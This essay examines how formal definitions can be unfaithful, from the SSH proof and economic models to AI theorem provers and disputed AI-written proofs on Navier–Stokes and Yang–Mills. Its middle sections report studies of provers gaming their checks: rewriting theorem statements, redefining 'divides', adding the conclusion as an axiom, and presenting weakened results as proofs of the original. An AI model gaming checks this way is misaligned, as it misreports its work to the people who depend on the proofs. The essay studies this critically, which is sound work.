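Bellare and colleagues knew that decryption could fail in several ways, but they treated it as a single step, as was normal in models of encryption at the time. Nothing suggests that they chose the model to get the result. The whole field had found this simplification convenient, and it happened to hide a real attack. Unfaithful definitions probably arise this way more often than through a deliberate search. An AI system that learned from the existing literature could pick up such simplifications too, even if nobody rewarded it for finished proofs.

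### How cryptographers repaired the definition

The OpenSSH team first responded that the public report of the attack lacked the technical detail needed to assess it. OpenSSH 5.2 later changed the default settings to prefer counter mode, a way of encrypting that resists the attacks. One of the three surviving versions uses this mode.

Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, then formally analysed SSH in counter mode under a new model, in which the attacker can deliver an encrypted message in fragments and the receiver's behaviour can depend on what it has decrypted so far. They proved that counter mode is also secure under this definition. They wrote that the 2009 attacks had partially invalidated the earlier analysis, which seems about right, since three of the four versions survived.

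Koblitz and Menezes (2013) argue in *Another look at security definitions* that SSH was not an isolated case. They examined security definitions for digital signatures, encryption with a shared key, and systems that leak some of their secrets, and found a surprising amount of uncertainty about which definitions were right. Even logically elegant definitions that captured some aspects of security missed many types of attack.

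Defenders of provable security reply that mistakes and revisions are a normal part of science. On this view, a precise definition is useful even when it is incomplete, because people can see what is missing and add it. The SSH case partly supports them. Albrecht and colleagues could name the features that the 2002 model lacked, and a better model appeared within about a year. Without a written model, it would have been harder to tell which part of the security argument had failed.

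Cryptographers also teach students to question definitions. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *How to Compare/Contrast Security Definitions* explains that a definition can't really be wrong but can "fail to adequately capture your intuition". It compares two definitions of secure encryption. One requires that encrypted messages look random, and the other that an attacker can't tell which of two messages was encrypted. A cipher can meet the second without meeting the first. For example, if we take a cipher that meets both and add two zeros to the end of every encrypted message, the result no longer looks random, but an attacker still can't tell which message was encrypted.

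The defence is a weaker account of what a proof was worth before the revision. Someone who read in 2005 that a version of SSH would "provably resist" an attack had no easy way to know that the model left out the length field. About seven years passed between the proof and the published attack, even though many people in the field are paid to look for attacks.

### Why economics has more trouble

A working attack is very strong evidence that a security definition has missed something. Other researchers can repeat the attack and check its success rate. One attack is enough, and people who like the definition can't explain it away by saying that all models simplify. But the lack of a known attack doesn't show that the definition is complete, because researchers might not have tried the right one.

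Economists rarely have such decisive evidence. They can't make a country's banks borrow 95% of their funding and then rerun history with 50%. When a crisis comes, people can blame it on something the model never claimed to cover. Saint-Paul (2011) studies this problem in *The possibility of ideological bias in structural macroeconomics models* by modelling an expert with political preferences who designs the model that everyone else uses. The expert can adjust six parameters to influence policy, but only in ways that keep the model consistent with what people observe when they act on it. These observations limit how far the expert can bias the model, but they don't force the expert to be honest.

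Agent foundations looks more like economics than cryptography here, since few of its definitions have yet faced any outside test.

### What changes when proofs are cheap

Theorists could always search for convenient assumptions, but each attempt took work. If solving one model takes a month, a theorist can try perhaps a dozen sets of assumptions in a year. An AI prover could let the same person try hundreds in a day.

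Suppose that a conclusion follows from only 2% of the sets of assumptions that a referee would accept, and that a theorist picks sets independently at random. The chance of finding at least one that works in k attempts is 1 − 0.98ᵏ, which is about 10% for 5 attempts, 64% for 50 and over 99.99% for 500. These percentages are only illustrative, but as attempts become easier to make, a published theorem becomes weaker evidence that its conclusion follows from many reasonable assumptions. Finding a suitable set within 5 attempts suggests that a fair number of sets work, whereas a theorist who makes 500 attempts would almost certainly find one even if only 2% did.

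The same tools could help sceptics. Philosophers of economics have suggested that a result deserves more confidence if it still holds when its assumptions change. Thoma examines this idea in a master's thesis and traces it to the biologist Richard Levins. A referee with a good prover could vary a paper's assumptions and find out how small a change makes the conclusion fail. In the toy model of banking, the recommendation of 100% debt would fail as soon as c rose above b/2.

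The referee would still have to decide which variations are realistic, and a prover does not make that step easier. Pfleiderer's filter depends on someone reading the assumptions and comparing them with what they know about the world. If theorists can produce models much faster than readers can check their assumptions, more models will go unfiltered.

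## What do AI provers do when they write their own statements and definitions?

AI provers sometimes change a theorem to make it easier to prove, and training that rewards proofs can make this more common. There is less evidence that they change definitions for the same reason. In one training run, a prover learned to redefine the concepts behind a theorem, but most other studies have found definitions that were wrong or clumsy for reasons that may be unrelated to proofs.

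An ordinary translation mistake can make a theorem easier to prove, or harder, as in the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem. If training selects for provability, mistakes that make theorems easier to prove should become more common when proofs earn a reward. To show this, a study needs a comparison, such as the same prover trained with and without a penalty for changing the theorem, because counting wrong statements only shows that AI systems make errors.

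### A prover that rewrites the theorem

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) came closest to a controlled test in *GAR*, where they trained two AI models, a fuser and a prover, against each other. The fuser combined pairs of existing maths problems into harder ones, a separate AI model translated these into Lean, and the prover made 16 attempts at each. Every training step used 1,024 new problems. The researchers rewarded the prover for correct proofs, and rewarded the fuser more when fewer of the prover's attempts succeeded, as long as at least one did.

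Provers of this type correct their own work as they go, and sometimes they also change the theorem. They may simplify the statement and prove the simpler version. Wang and colleagues normally penalised this. A proof of an altered statement earned the prover a reward of 0.5 instead of 1, and the fuser also lost reward when the prover altered its problems. To test the penalty's effect, they trained an existing prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, with the penalty removed for both models.

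Without the penalty, the share of theorems the prover altered rose at each step, from 43% at the start of training to 74% at the fourth step. With the penalty, it stayed below 40% throughout. Wang and colleagues call the rise a sign of reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. The comparison is good evidence of selection, because the same starting model altered far more theorems when it was not penalised for doing so.

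The 74% is easy to misread, though. A theorem counts as altered if any of the 16 attempts changed it. If each attempt had the same chance q of changing the statement, the share of theorems with at least one change would be

1 − (1 − q)¹⁶

and a q of about 8% would be enough to give 74%. The same formula gives a q of about 3% at the start. These are minimum values, because the average would have to be higher if the changes were concentrated in certain theorems. So the prover may have altered the statement in as few as one attempt in 12 by the end, although even on this low estimate the rate more than doubled.

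The experiment has other limits. The prover had 8 billion parameters, which was small even in 2025, and there were only five measurements from one training run. Some of the changes may have been genuine repairs, since an AI model had translated the statements and could have made mistakes. Wang and colleagues kept the penalty mild because they thought a strict ban would suppress useful self-correction. They also removed the penalty from both models at once, so the fuser was no longer penalised for producing problems that the prover would alter, and part of the rise could have come from a change in the problems. The experiment covered only statements, so it did not test whether the prover would invent a convenient definition.

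More capable AI systems make similar changes. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which several AI agents plan, write and check proofs of research-level theorems in ordinary mathematical prose. While developing it, they tried coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These agents sometimes strengthened an assumption, weakened the conclusion or proved only a special case, then presented the result as a proof of the original theorem.

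All three changes tend to make a theorem easier to prove, so they look more like selection than random error. But An and colleagues do not report how often the agents made these changes, or whether they made the opposite changes just as often. QED now compares the user's problem word by word with the one the agents solved.

### A prover that redefines the concepts

Checking that a theorem's wording hasn't changed doesn't help if the prover can change what the words mean. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes training a 560-billion-parameter prover with such a check. The training software confirmed that the code compiled and that the theorem was the same as before, but it let the prover edit everything around the theorem. Provers need some of this freedom, for example to add intermediate results. Around the 80th training step, the success rate jumped.

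The team found that the prover had learned to cheat, and they sorted its methods into nine patterns. Some, such as adding a false axiom, had little to do with definitions. Others changed the concepts that the theorem used. The paper illustrates one of these with a competition problem about a set S of positive whole numbers. For every n in S, the set also contains every positive number that divides 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ, and the task is to prove that S contains all the positive whole numbers. This is easy if one first redefines "divides" so that every number divides every other. The theorem still looks the same, and the proof is valid under the new definition.

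The team then wrote a stricter check and resumed training from step 80. They compared the cheating version of the prover with the repaired one on 1,024 training problems.

| | Cheating version (step 100) | Repaired version (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the old checks | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Also passed the stricter check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The repaired version produced about 75% more valid proofs than the cheating version, although the cheating version did far better on the old checks. Of the 999 proofs from the cheating version that the old checks accepted, 713 failed the stricter check.

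This is probably the best evidence so far that rewarding proofs can lead an AI system to change definitions, and it shows that the problem is not confined to small models. However, *LongCat-Flash-Prover* doesn't report how often each pattern occurred, so redefinitions may have been only a small part of the cheating. The prover was also changing concepts that already had a settled meaning. A program can catch a false definition of "divides" because Lean's library contains the right one, but no such reference exists when a researcher asks an AI system to define "agent".

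### Models that invent their own predicates

AI models don't always cheat when they can. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems written in English. For each problem, the model had to invent predicates (formal versions of properties and relations, such as "is blue"), write the premises as axioms, and try to prove the conclusion or its negation. This resembles work in agent foundations more closely than most tests do, because no library contains the right predicates. Kim and colleagues counted an error as gaming only if it led to a proof that a faithful translation would not have allowed.

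They also tested prompts meant to induce unfaithful translations. In some runs they told the model which answer to prove, and they ran each problem once with each of two opposite answers, so at most one of the two proofs should have been possible. In other runs they added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

The models mostly translated the problems faithfully. In one of the two problem sets, 35.5% of the conclusions were true, so a perfect and honest model told to prove the conclusion would have reported failure on 64.5% of the problems. GPT-5 failed to give a proof in 65.7% of cases. Errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out, but when Kim and colleagues had another AI model classify 124 wrong answers, it classified 95 as resting on faithful translations. The hint did seem to have some effect. About 35% of the wrong answers given with it involved an unfaithful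 translation, compared with 16% of those given without it, although these percentages represent only 17 and 12 cases.

GPT-5 did worse when Kim and colleagues split the work into two stages, where it first translated the problem and then had to prove the result without changing the translation. Over three runs, it added made-up axioms in 107 cases, despite an explicit instruction not to modify the axioms. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers analysed further, the new axiom was the conclusion GPT-5 was supposed to prove.

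GPT-5 tended to invent axioms after its first attempts had failed. On problems where it invented axioms in some runs but not in others, it used an average of 2.06 attempts when it invented an axiom and 1.31 when it didn't. Separating translation from proof was meant to protect the translation, but it also prevented GPT-5 from going back to correct a wrong translation.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms, but in one translation it built a missing assumption into a premise. The premise said that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. No premise connected Tokyo to the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 noted in its written reasoning that treating the premise as a claim about the last summer Olympics "would make the theorem trivial", and then translated the premise that way.

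Of all the examples in these studies, this one comes closest to showing a model choosing the more provable of two formal versions. The example is mild because many people would read the premise the same way, and the answer key marks the conclusion as true. GPT-5 treated the place and the event as distinct, could not find a proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It still answered "uncertain", on the grounds that the axiom was not legitimate.

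The study counts against the idea that AI models will exploit every loophole in a formalization. It can't show what happens when training rewards proofs, because Kim and colleagues did no training. They also missed some errors. For example, their AI judge did not notice when DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. Most of their tests also let the models honestly report failure, an option that people who run long formalization projects sometimes remove.

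### An expert reviews 62 definitions

*Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) describes one such project. (Lean programmers write "sorry" in place of a missing proof.) Ilin and Nugent used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to formalize Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result in algebraic geometry. The agent often said it was stuck, so its instructions came to include the line "You are NOT allowed to say that you are blocked."

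The agent followed a textbook proof and finished in nine working days, producing about 5,000 lines of code with no missing proofs. One of the two authors, a Lean expert, then spent a week reviewing the code. AI agents worked on the expert's complaints for about two weeks, and the expert reviewed the new version.

Definitions were the weakest part of the code in both reviews. The agent had written 62 of its own, and the reviewer approved of just one. That definition extended Mathlib's existing construction for open sets to closed sets, so the agent had a good model to copy. The agents fixed the file names and made every specific change to the theorem statements that the review had asked for, but the definitions did not noticeably improve.

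But almost all of the faults were in reusability rather than fidelity. One definition applied only to sheaves of abelian groups (a sheaf attaches data to the regions of a space), although the same idea works much more widely. Another was a new name for "n is less than the dimension of X". A third duplicated a definition from Mathlib under the name `sheafH_filtered_colimit_h1_sectionsFunctor`, which refers to three things unrelated to it. Such definitions don't weaken the theorem, but they make the code hard to build on, partly because Lean's automatic tools may not recognise that two names stand for the same thing.

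The review also found the agent choosing statements because they were easy to prove. It would start to prove that x = y, find that the rest of the argument only needed "if x = 0 then y = 0", and prove that instead. Ilin and Nugent describe this as taking the path of least resistance. This is a kind of selection for provability, but it did not harm the final theorem, because the weaker statement was true and sufficient for the proof.

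It was harmless because humans had written the main theorem using only definitions already in Mathlib. Ilin and Nugent point out that this stopped the agent from making the theorem trivially true with its own definitions. The theorem would have kept its intended meaning even if some of the 62 definitions had been unfaithful. The review therefore doesn't show whether the agent would have distorted a definition that the theorem's meaning depended on. A theorem about corrigibility would lack this protection if the AI system had also written the definition of corrigibility, because that definition would be part of the theorem's statement.

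### Errors when there is no proof to gain

AI systems also write vacuous statements when they aren't asked for a proof. *LEAN-GAP* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) had six systems translate all 1,966 exercises in a graduate algebra textbook into Lean and leave the proofs blank. An AI judge rated how well each file matched its exercise, and a separate program searched the code for suspicious patterns, most of which make a statement trivial. The simplest pattern is a theorem whose conclusion is "True".

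| System | Faithful | Partly faithful | Unfaithful | Vacuous | Suspicious pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 46.8% | 5.9% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemma4-31B | 21.3% | 61.6% | 15.8% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B | 24.3% | 47.9% | 22.5% | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 25.8% | 54.7% | 17.3% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 2.7% | 28.8% | 48.3% | 20.2% | 4.6% |
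| Codex (with retries) | 51.2% | 38.4% | 5.8% | 4.6% | not counted |

The first four columns of figures are the judge's ratings of whole files. The last is the share of individual definitions and theorems that matched at least one pattern. The judge's ratings are only a rough guide, because nobody calibrated them against experts.

The most common suspicious pattern in GPT-5's code was a claim that something exists, without any condition on what that thing is. GPT-5 also defined a concept as "True" 14 times, which none of the other four models in the count did. If a file defined "solvable group" as "True", every group would count as solvable. The proof that a particular group is solvable would then take one line, and someone who read only the theorem would not notice the problem.

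These errors are not evidence of selection, because a system that doesn't have to prove a statement gains nothing by making it easier. But selection could start as soon as someone passed the statements to a prover. Suppose the prover could prove all of GPT-5's vacuous statements and 10% of its faithful ones. Of those two groups, vacuous statements would make up about 5% of the files but 33% of the proofs, even if the prover altered nothing.

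The results for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may be weak evidence of selection. Codex also used GPT-5, but it retried each exercise until the code compiled or it ran out of attempts. It got at least some code to compile for 95.5% of the exercises, compared with 44.1% for GPT-5 on its own. Codex was less likely to use the wrong mathematical object (6% of files, against 14%), but it was more likely to state a weaker conclusion than the exercise required (17% against 10%) and to leave out hypotheses (15% against 10%).

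One explanation is that deleting part of a statement is an easy fix when that part doesn't compile. Lee and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and they warn that Codex and the single-attempt systems are not directly comparable. The results for vacuous statements are also mixed. The judge rated more of Codex's files as vacuous overall, but applied its separate tag for a vacuous statement to slightly fewer of them (110, against 137 for GPT-5).

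Lee and colleagues also noticed that a prover could game some of their exercises. These exercises ask for a value, such as the order of each element of a group (the number of times one must combine the element with itself to get the identity). The Lean version leaves a definition called "answer" blank, and the prover must fill it in and prove it correct. A prover could define the answer as "the order of this element" and would then only have to prove that the order equals itself. Lee and colleagues wrote a script to reject such answers, but do not report that any prover had given one.

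A much smaller check by hand found similar errors. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), the first author compared seven successful AI formalizations with the original statements and judged only four to be faithful. One of the others had a "sorry" in its central definition, another covered only one direction of an equivalence, and the third reduced an event and a measure to trivial ones. Seven cases are too few for a useful error rate, and the check did not test whether the errors made anything easier to prove.

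### Code that covers only part of a paper

Unfinished work can produce a similar bias. This may explain why, in about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. According to the Xena post that counted them, OpenAI seems to have published its papers while some of the formalizations were incomplete, and released whatever code it had.

If so, the mismatch is not evidence that a prover swapped a hard theorem for an easy one. But the parts that were ready in time were probably easier to formalize on average, so someone who judged the papers by their Lean code would see a sample that leaned towards the easier results. Finishing the formalization would fix this mismatch, but it would not fix a misleading definition.

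### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that lets a prover choose among rival definitions of a concept and measures how faithful its choices are. Such an experiment would have to give the prover the freedom that Kim and colleagues gave their models, reward it for proofs, and compare its choices with those of a prover that had no such reward.

The easiest place to start would be a concept with an agreed definition, such as continuity. Roughly speaking, a function is continuous if small enough changes to the input make only small changes to the output. How small the input changes must be can depend on the starting point. A subtly wrong definition might require the same limit on input changes to work everywhere, which is a stronger property called uniform continuity. Under the correct definition, a continuous function on the numbers between 0 and 1, excluding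 the endpoints, can be unbounded. For example, 1/x is continuous there and grows without limit near 0. Under the wrong definition, every continuous function there is bounded, so a prover trying to prove that claim could succeed by choosing the wrong definition.

Researchers could write 20 definitions of continuity, five of them equivalent to the standard one, and let the prover use any of them to prove a list of claims. The set would include several correct versions because an informal idea can have many valid formalizations, as *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) notes. A prover that picked at random would choose a wrong definition 75% of the time. If the rate of wrong choices rose during training, but stayed flat for a second prover whose rewards did not depend on finding proofs, that would be direct evidence that training selected for provability.

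The result might not apply to agency, since nobody can say beforehand which definitions of agency are right. But it would give a measured correlation between provability and fidelity for at least one concept, and show whether training worsens it.

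## Which versions of the Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills problems did AI solve?

In September and October 2026, OpenAI announced AI-written proofs concerning two of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Both proofs were valid, but there was disagreement about what they proved. The official problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, had several acceptable answers, and OpenAI's system proved one that many experts cared less about. For Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the physics of fundamental forces, OpenAI's formal statement was at first too weak, and a committee of experts had to strengthen it.

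### The four official options

The Navier–Stokes equations relate the velocity u of a fluid, at every point and time, to its pressure p:

```
∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f
∇ · u = 0
```

The left side of the first line is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. The right side lists what can accelerate it: friction with the surrounding fluid (ν is the viscosity), differences in pressure, and an external force f. The second line means the fluid can't be compressed.

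A flow "blows up" if it starts out smooth but its speed grows without limit within a finite time. Real fluids can't flow infinitely fast, so at that point the equations would no longer describe one. Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, the official problem statement from 2000, asks for a proof of any one of four claims. Leaving out some technical conditions, they are:

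| Option | Setting | Force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| B | A pattern that repeats in space | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| C | All of space | Any smooth force | Some starting flow and force lead to a breakdown |
| D | A pattern that repeats in space | Any smooth force | Some starting flow and force lead to a breakdown |

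Options A and C could both have been true, even though they look like opposites. Disproving A requires a flow that breaks down without a force. Such a flow would also prove C, since zero counts as a smooth force. But a flow that breaks down under a nonzero force proves C and leaves A open.

A much simpler made-up equation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a quantity x changes at the rate

x⁴ sin²(πx) + f

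The first term is zero whenever x is a whole number, so without a force x cannot pass the next whole number and never blows up. Now suppose f = 1 and x starts at 0. The force pushes x past every whole number, and going from n to n + 1 takes at most 1/√(1 + n⁴) units of time. These times add up to less than 2.4, so x blows up before then. A much weaker constant force would also make x blow up, but later.

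### What OpenAI proved

OpenAI's system proved options C and D. In its version of C, the fluid starts at rest. For any viscosity, some smooth force acting only within a limited region makes the fluid blow up at time 1 while its total kinetic energy stays finite. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once for about 88 hours, and the Lean verification took another 17. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

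In the first paragraph of its announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI called the result a solution to the problem and did not mention the force. Pfleiderer described how economists' assumptions get lost in the same way.

The force matters because of how the proof obtains it. Rearranging the first equation gives

f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − ν∇²u + ∇p

Anyone can choose a pressure and an incompressible flow that blows up, then use this formula to calculate the force that would drive the flow. This alone does not solve the official problem, which requires a smooth force, because the force will normally blow up along with the flow. The hard part is finding a flow for which the infinite terms cancel.

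*Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) explains how OpenAI's proof does this. The proof begins with a flow that keeps roughly the same shape as it shrinks and speeds up. The force needed to drive this flow would be infinite at the end, so the proof adds rapidly oscillating pulses whose average effect cancels the infinite part. After further corrections, the remaining force is smooth.

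### Why the method needs the force

Most researchers who worked on the problem wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up by itself. The mathematician Luis Silvestre considered the Clay problem settled but the main problem about the equations unsolved (quoted in Howlett, *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Scientific American, September 2026).

By then a theorem supported him. In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) asked whether OpenAI's construction could work without a force. They relied on two of its features. First, the flow is exactly symmetric around an axis within a small core that shrinks to a point as the blow-up approaches. Second, the flow averaged around the axis obeys growth limits, which allow its speed to grow only slightly faster than 1/√(1 − t) as t approaches 1.

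Their argument depends on the difference between smooth and analytic functions. A smooth function has derivatives of every order, but it can be zero in one region and non-zero in the next. An analytic function's values in any small region determine its values everywhere else. OpenAI's proof uses a force that is smooth but not analytic. A zero force is analytic, so a theorem about analytic forces also covers the case without a force.

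The force in OpenAI's construction can't be analytic, and it can't be zero throughout any region around the point of blow-up in the final moments. If the force were analytic, a classical theorem implies that the velocity would also be analytic at every moment before the blow-up. The flow matches any copy of itself rotated around the axis in the symmetric core, so the two would have to match throughout the surrounding region, and the whole flow there would be symmetric. But Constantin and colleagues also prove that a fully symmetric flow within those growth limits can't blow up.

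Howlett describes this as proof that OpenAI's method can never solve the problem without a force, which is fair if "method" means a construction with both features. Constantin and colleagues did not rule out other kinds of blow-up or claim to have checked OpenAI's proof. Silvestre went further and said that Constantin and colleagues had essentially proved the forced problem to be different from the one people wanted to solve. They had shown that this particular solution could not be carried over to the unforced problem, but blow-up could still be possible in both.

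They also mention a case in which the answers may differ. In a simplified model that tracks how motion passes between larger and smaller scales, Palasek proved that a smooth force can cause a blow-up. He also wrote, without proof, that the force can't be dropped in the range of the model he associates with three dimensions.

### Was the forced version a loophole?

Howlett writes that the AI had found and exploited a loophole in the question. If so, people had left it there 26 years earlier by allowing a force in options C and D of the official statement. People had also started to use it before the AI did: Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years building forces that make fluids blow up, although Martínez-Zoroa agreed that most other groups were working on the problem without a force.

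The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained in a September post that their approach is to repeatedly add small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow. The existing flow amplifies each correction until that correction dominates, just in time for the next one to be added. Their early results needed rather rough forces. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with considerable help from AI, extended the approach to smooth forces for several equations, including the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. They released this work on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result the next day.

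Córdoba also defends the forced problem on physical grounds, telling Howlett that all known fluids are under some external force, so it makes sense to include one. This is a good reason to study forces in general, but a weaker defence of this particular force. Uniform gravity, the obvious example of an external force, changes only the pressure of an incompressible fluid that fills all of space, not its flow. A force that makes a fluid blow up needs a very specific pattern in space and time.

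The force doesn't have to be strong. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) includes a version in which the force can be arbitrarily weak, as long as the fluid is already moving at the start. In the version that starts from rest, the force fades towards the point of blow-up faster than any power of the distance to that point. Critics who call the force contrived are right about its shape, but it is not an enormous push that causes the blow-up by itself.

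Any proof of blow-up without a force would also have proved option C, so C can't be harder to prove than unforced blow-up and may well be easier. A mathematician who wanted the prize would have the same reason as an AI system to try C. The result fits the idea that a search will end at the easiest acceptable statement, but the AI chose from a list that people had written and didn't invent a convenient version of the problem.

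It is also unclear how far the AI chose the forced route independently. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it set its agents to work after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. Buckmaster said that OpenAI started only after receiving information about his work with Alpöge. According to The Pioneer, OpenAI said that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Even without any such information or data, the agents could have learned of the forced approach from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers.

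### A proof without a force

Alpöge and Buckmaster solved the problem two months after Silvestre called it unsolved. On 20 November, they released a proof, with a Lean formalization, that a fluid can blow up without any force. According to a note added to *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026), Anthropic's Claude found the proof under their guidance, and the starting flow is smooth and confined to a limited region. Option A is therefore false.

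They took a different route, as the theorem by Constantin and colleagues suggested would be necessary. The strategy is to use a computer to find an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) writes that experts had expected this strategy might work. He adds that the written proof still needed a lot of work to meet professional standards.

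OpenAI's theorem suggested what turned out to be the right answer to the question most experts were asking, but nobody could have known this from its proof. If every unforced flow had stayed smooth, the forced theorem would still have been true and Lean would still have accepted it. The new proof didn't settle whether it had been reasonable to ask for the forced version, but that disagreement mattered much less once both versions had an answer.

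### What it means for Yang–Mills theory to exist

In 1954, Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that now describes all the fundamental forces except gravity. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) explains that physicists use well-tested approximations and simulations to make predictions with it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether there is an exact theory behind the approximations, defined by axioms proved consistent with one another. Nobody had shown this for the quantum version of the theory in four dimensions (three of space and one of time).

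The square root of 2 raises a similar question on a much smaller scale. The squares of 1.4, 1.41 and 1.414 get closer to 2, and these numbers are accurate enough for carpentry. But this doesn't prove that any number has a square of exactly 2, and no fraction does. Mathematicians had to construct the real numbers to prove that such a number exists.

A proof that Yang–Mills theory exists must construct an object that meets the general requirements for a quantum field theory, such as having no negative probabilities. It must also show that this object is Yang–Mills theory, because other theories meet the same requirements, including one in which particles pass through each other without interacting.

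The blog's author had not expected AI companies to try the Yang–Mills problem so soon after Navier–Stokes. The difficulty was partly social, since researchers in the area had many competing sets of assumptions, and one might accept a construction as a solution while another found it completely unsatisfactory. An AI system could therefore produce a proof without persuading anybody that it proved the right statement.

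### A theorem that was "a bit too weak"

OpenAI took its result to David Gross, a Nobel prizewinner known for his work on Yang–Mills theory. He formed a committee with four other physicists and mathematicians, including Arthur Jaffe, a major figure in the effort to put such theories on a mathematical footing. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a statement dated 3 November, that they were checking whether the definitions and statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the code matched the informal account.

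The committee withheld the proof while it did this, which annoyed many outsiders. It began releasing the material on GitHub the following week, but Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, noted that part of it was still missing.

On 25 November the committee reported a problem with the formal theorem that OpenAI had first put forward. It was "a bit too weak", because proving it did not show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Douglas and colleagues also concluded that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work the construction builds on. They wrote that for such a problem a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard part is deciding "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

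The number example shows how a test can be too weak even when the construction is right. Suppose someone announces that the square root of 2 exists, and the test is a proof that the number they constructed is positive and has a square between 1.9 and 2.1. They may have constructed the right number, but the theorem doesn't show this, because 1.4 would also pass. A sceptic could ask for a proof that the number's square is exactly 2, which would rule out 1.4.

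Existence theorems are easy to weaken by leaving requirements out of a definition. Each one left out of the definition of Yang–Mills theory admits more theories that could make the existence claim true.

The committee's statement doesn't list the added properties, but the official description of the prize problem, which Jaffe wrote with Edward Witten, suggests one possible test. It says that the theory's behaviour at very short distances should match what physicists have already calculated, including how the force weakens there, which Gross helped to discover. A theory without interactions would fail this test because it has no force to weaken.

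This case is poor evidence that the AI preferred a theorem because it was easier. The construction passed the stronger tests, so the weak theorem had not hidden a false result. OpenAI or its system may simply have left out a requirement that an expert would have included. Without the committee, though, readers would have had a valid proof of a theorem weaker than the one announced, and would not have known whether the difference mattered. Solving the prize problem also requires proving a "mass gap", meaning that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero, and OpenAI's result did not cover this.

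### Why only one of the statements could be repaired

The Yang–Mills committee could repair the statement because its members broadly agreed on the theory they were looking for. They knew other properties it had to have, so they could add those as requirements and test the same construction again. Adding requirements to the Navier–Stokes theorem would not have helped in the same way, because the obvious one was that the force be zero, and Constantin and colleagues had proved that OpenAI's construction could not meet it. The unforced result therefore needed a new proof.

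The disagreements also differed in kind. Everyone could see that the Navier–Stokes theorem included a force, but mathematicians disagreed about how much that mattered. More checking would not have settled the disagreement, because the theorem matched the official option exactly. With Yang–Mills, the people who announced the result and the people who reviewed it wanted the same theorem, but the formal statement fell short of it.

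The repair took a five-person committee about a month, from OpenAI's announcement to the published verdict. One member had helped write the official problem. The repair also depended on decades of calculations, which the committee compared with the theory. The stronger tests could still cover only the properties that the members thought to ask for.

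## When is a proof evidence that a definition is right?

The Yang–Mills committee used its stronger theorems as tests that the wrong theory should have failed. Known theorems provide a similar test when people formalize a well-understood area of mathematics. Wrong definitions usually make some of those theorems false, so completing a long, hard proof is evidence that the definitions are right. This is a serious objection to the idea that rewarding proofs favours bad definitions, and in established mathematics it is often correct.

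### The finite simple groups

One example is the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of the 26 sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's AI agents formalized it in 24 days, using about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

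The definitions of these groups are in Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems build from human-audited roadmaps. The file with the theorem's statement imports over 250,000 lines from the library, including the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions that people do not seem to have checked carefully. Xena considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

A shorter list shows why. The prime numbers below 20 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. If someone types 18 instead of 19, the list no longer contains every prime below 20. Similarly, if an error in the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, turned it into some other group, the list would be missing a finite simple group, the real Monster. The theorem would then be false, and Axiom's agents could not have proved it.

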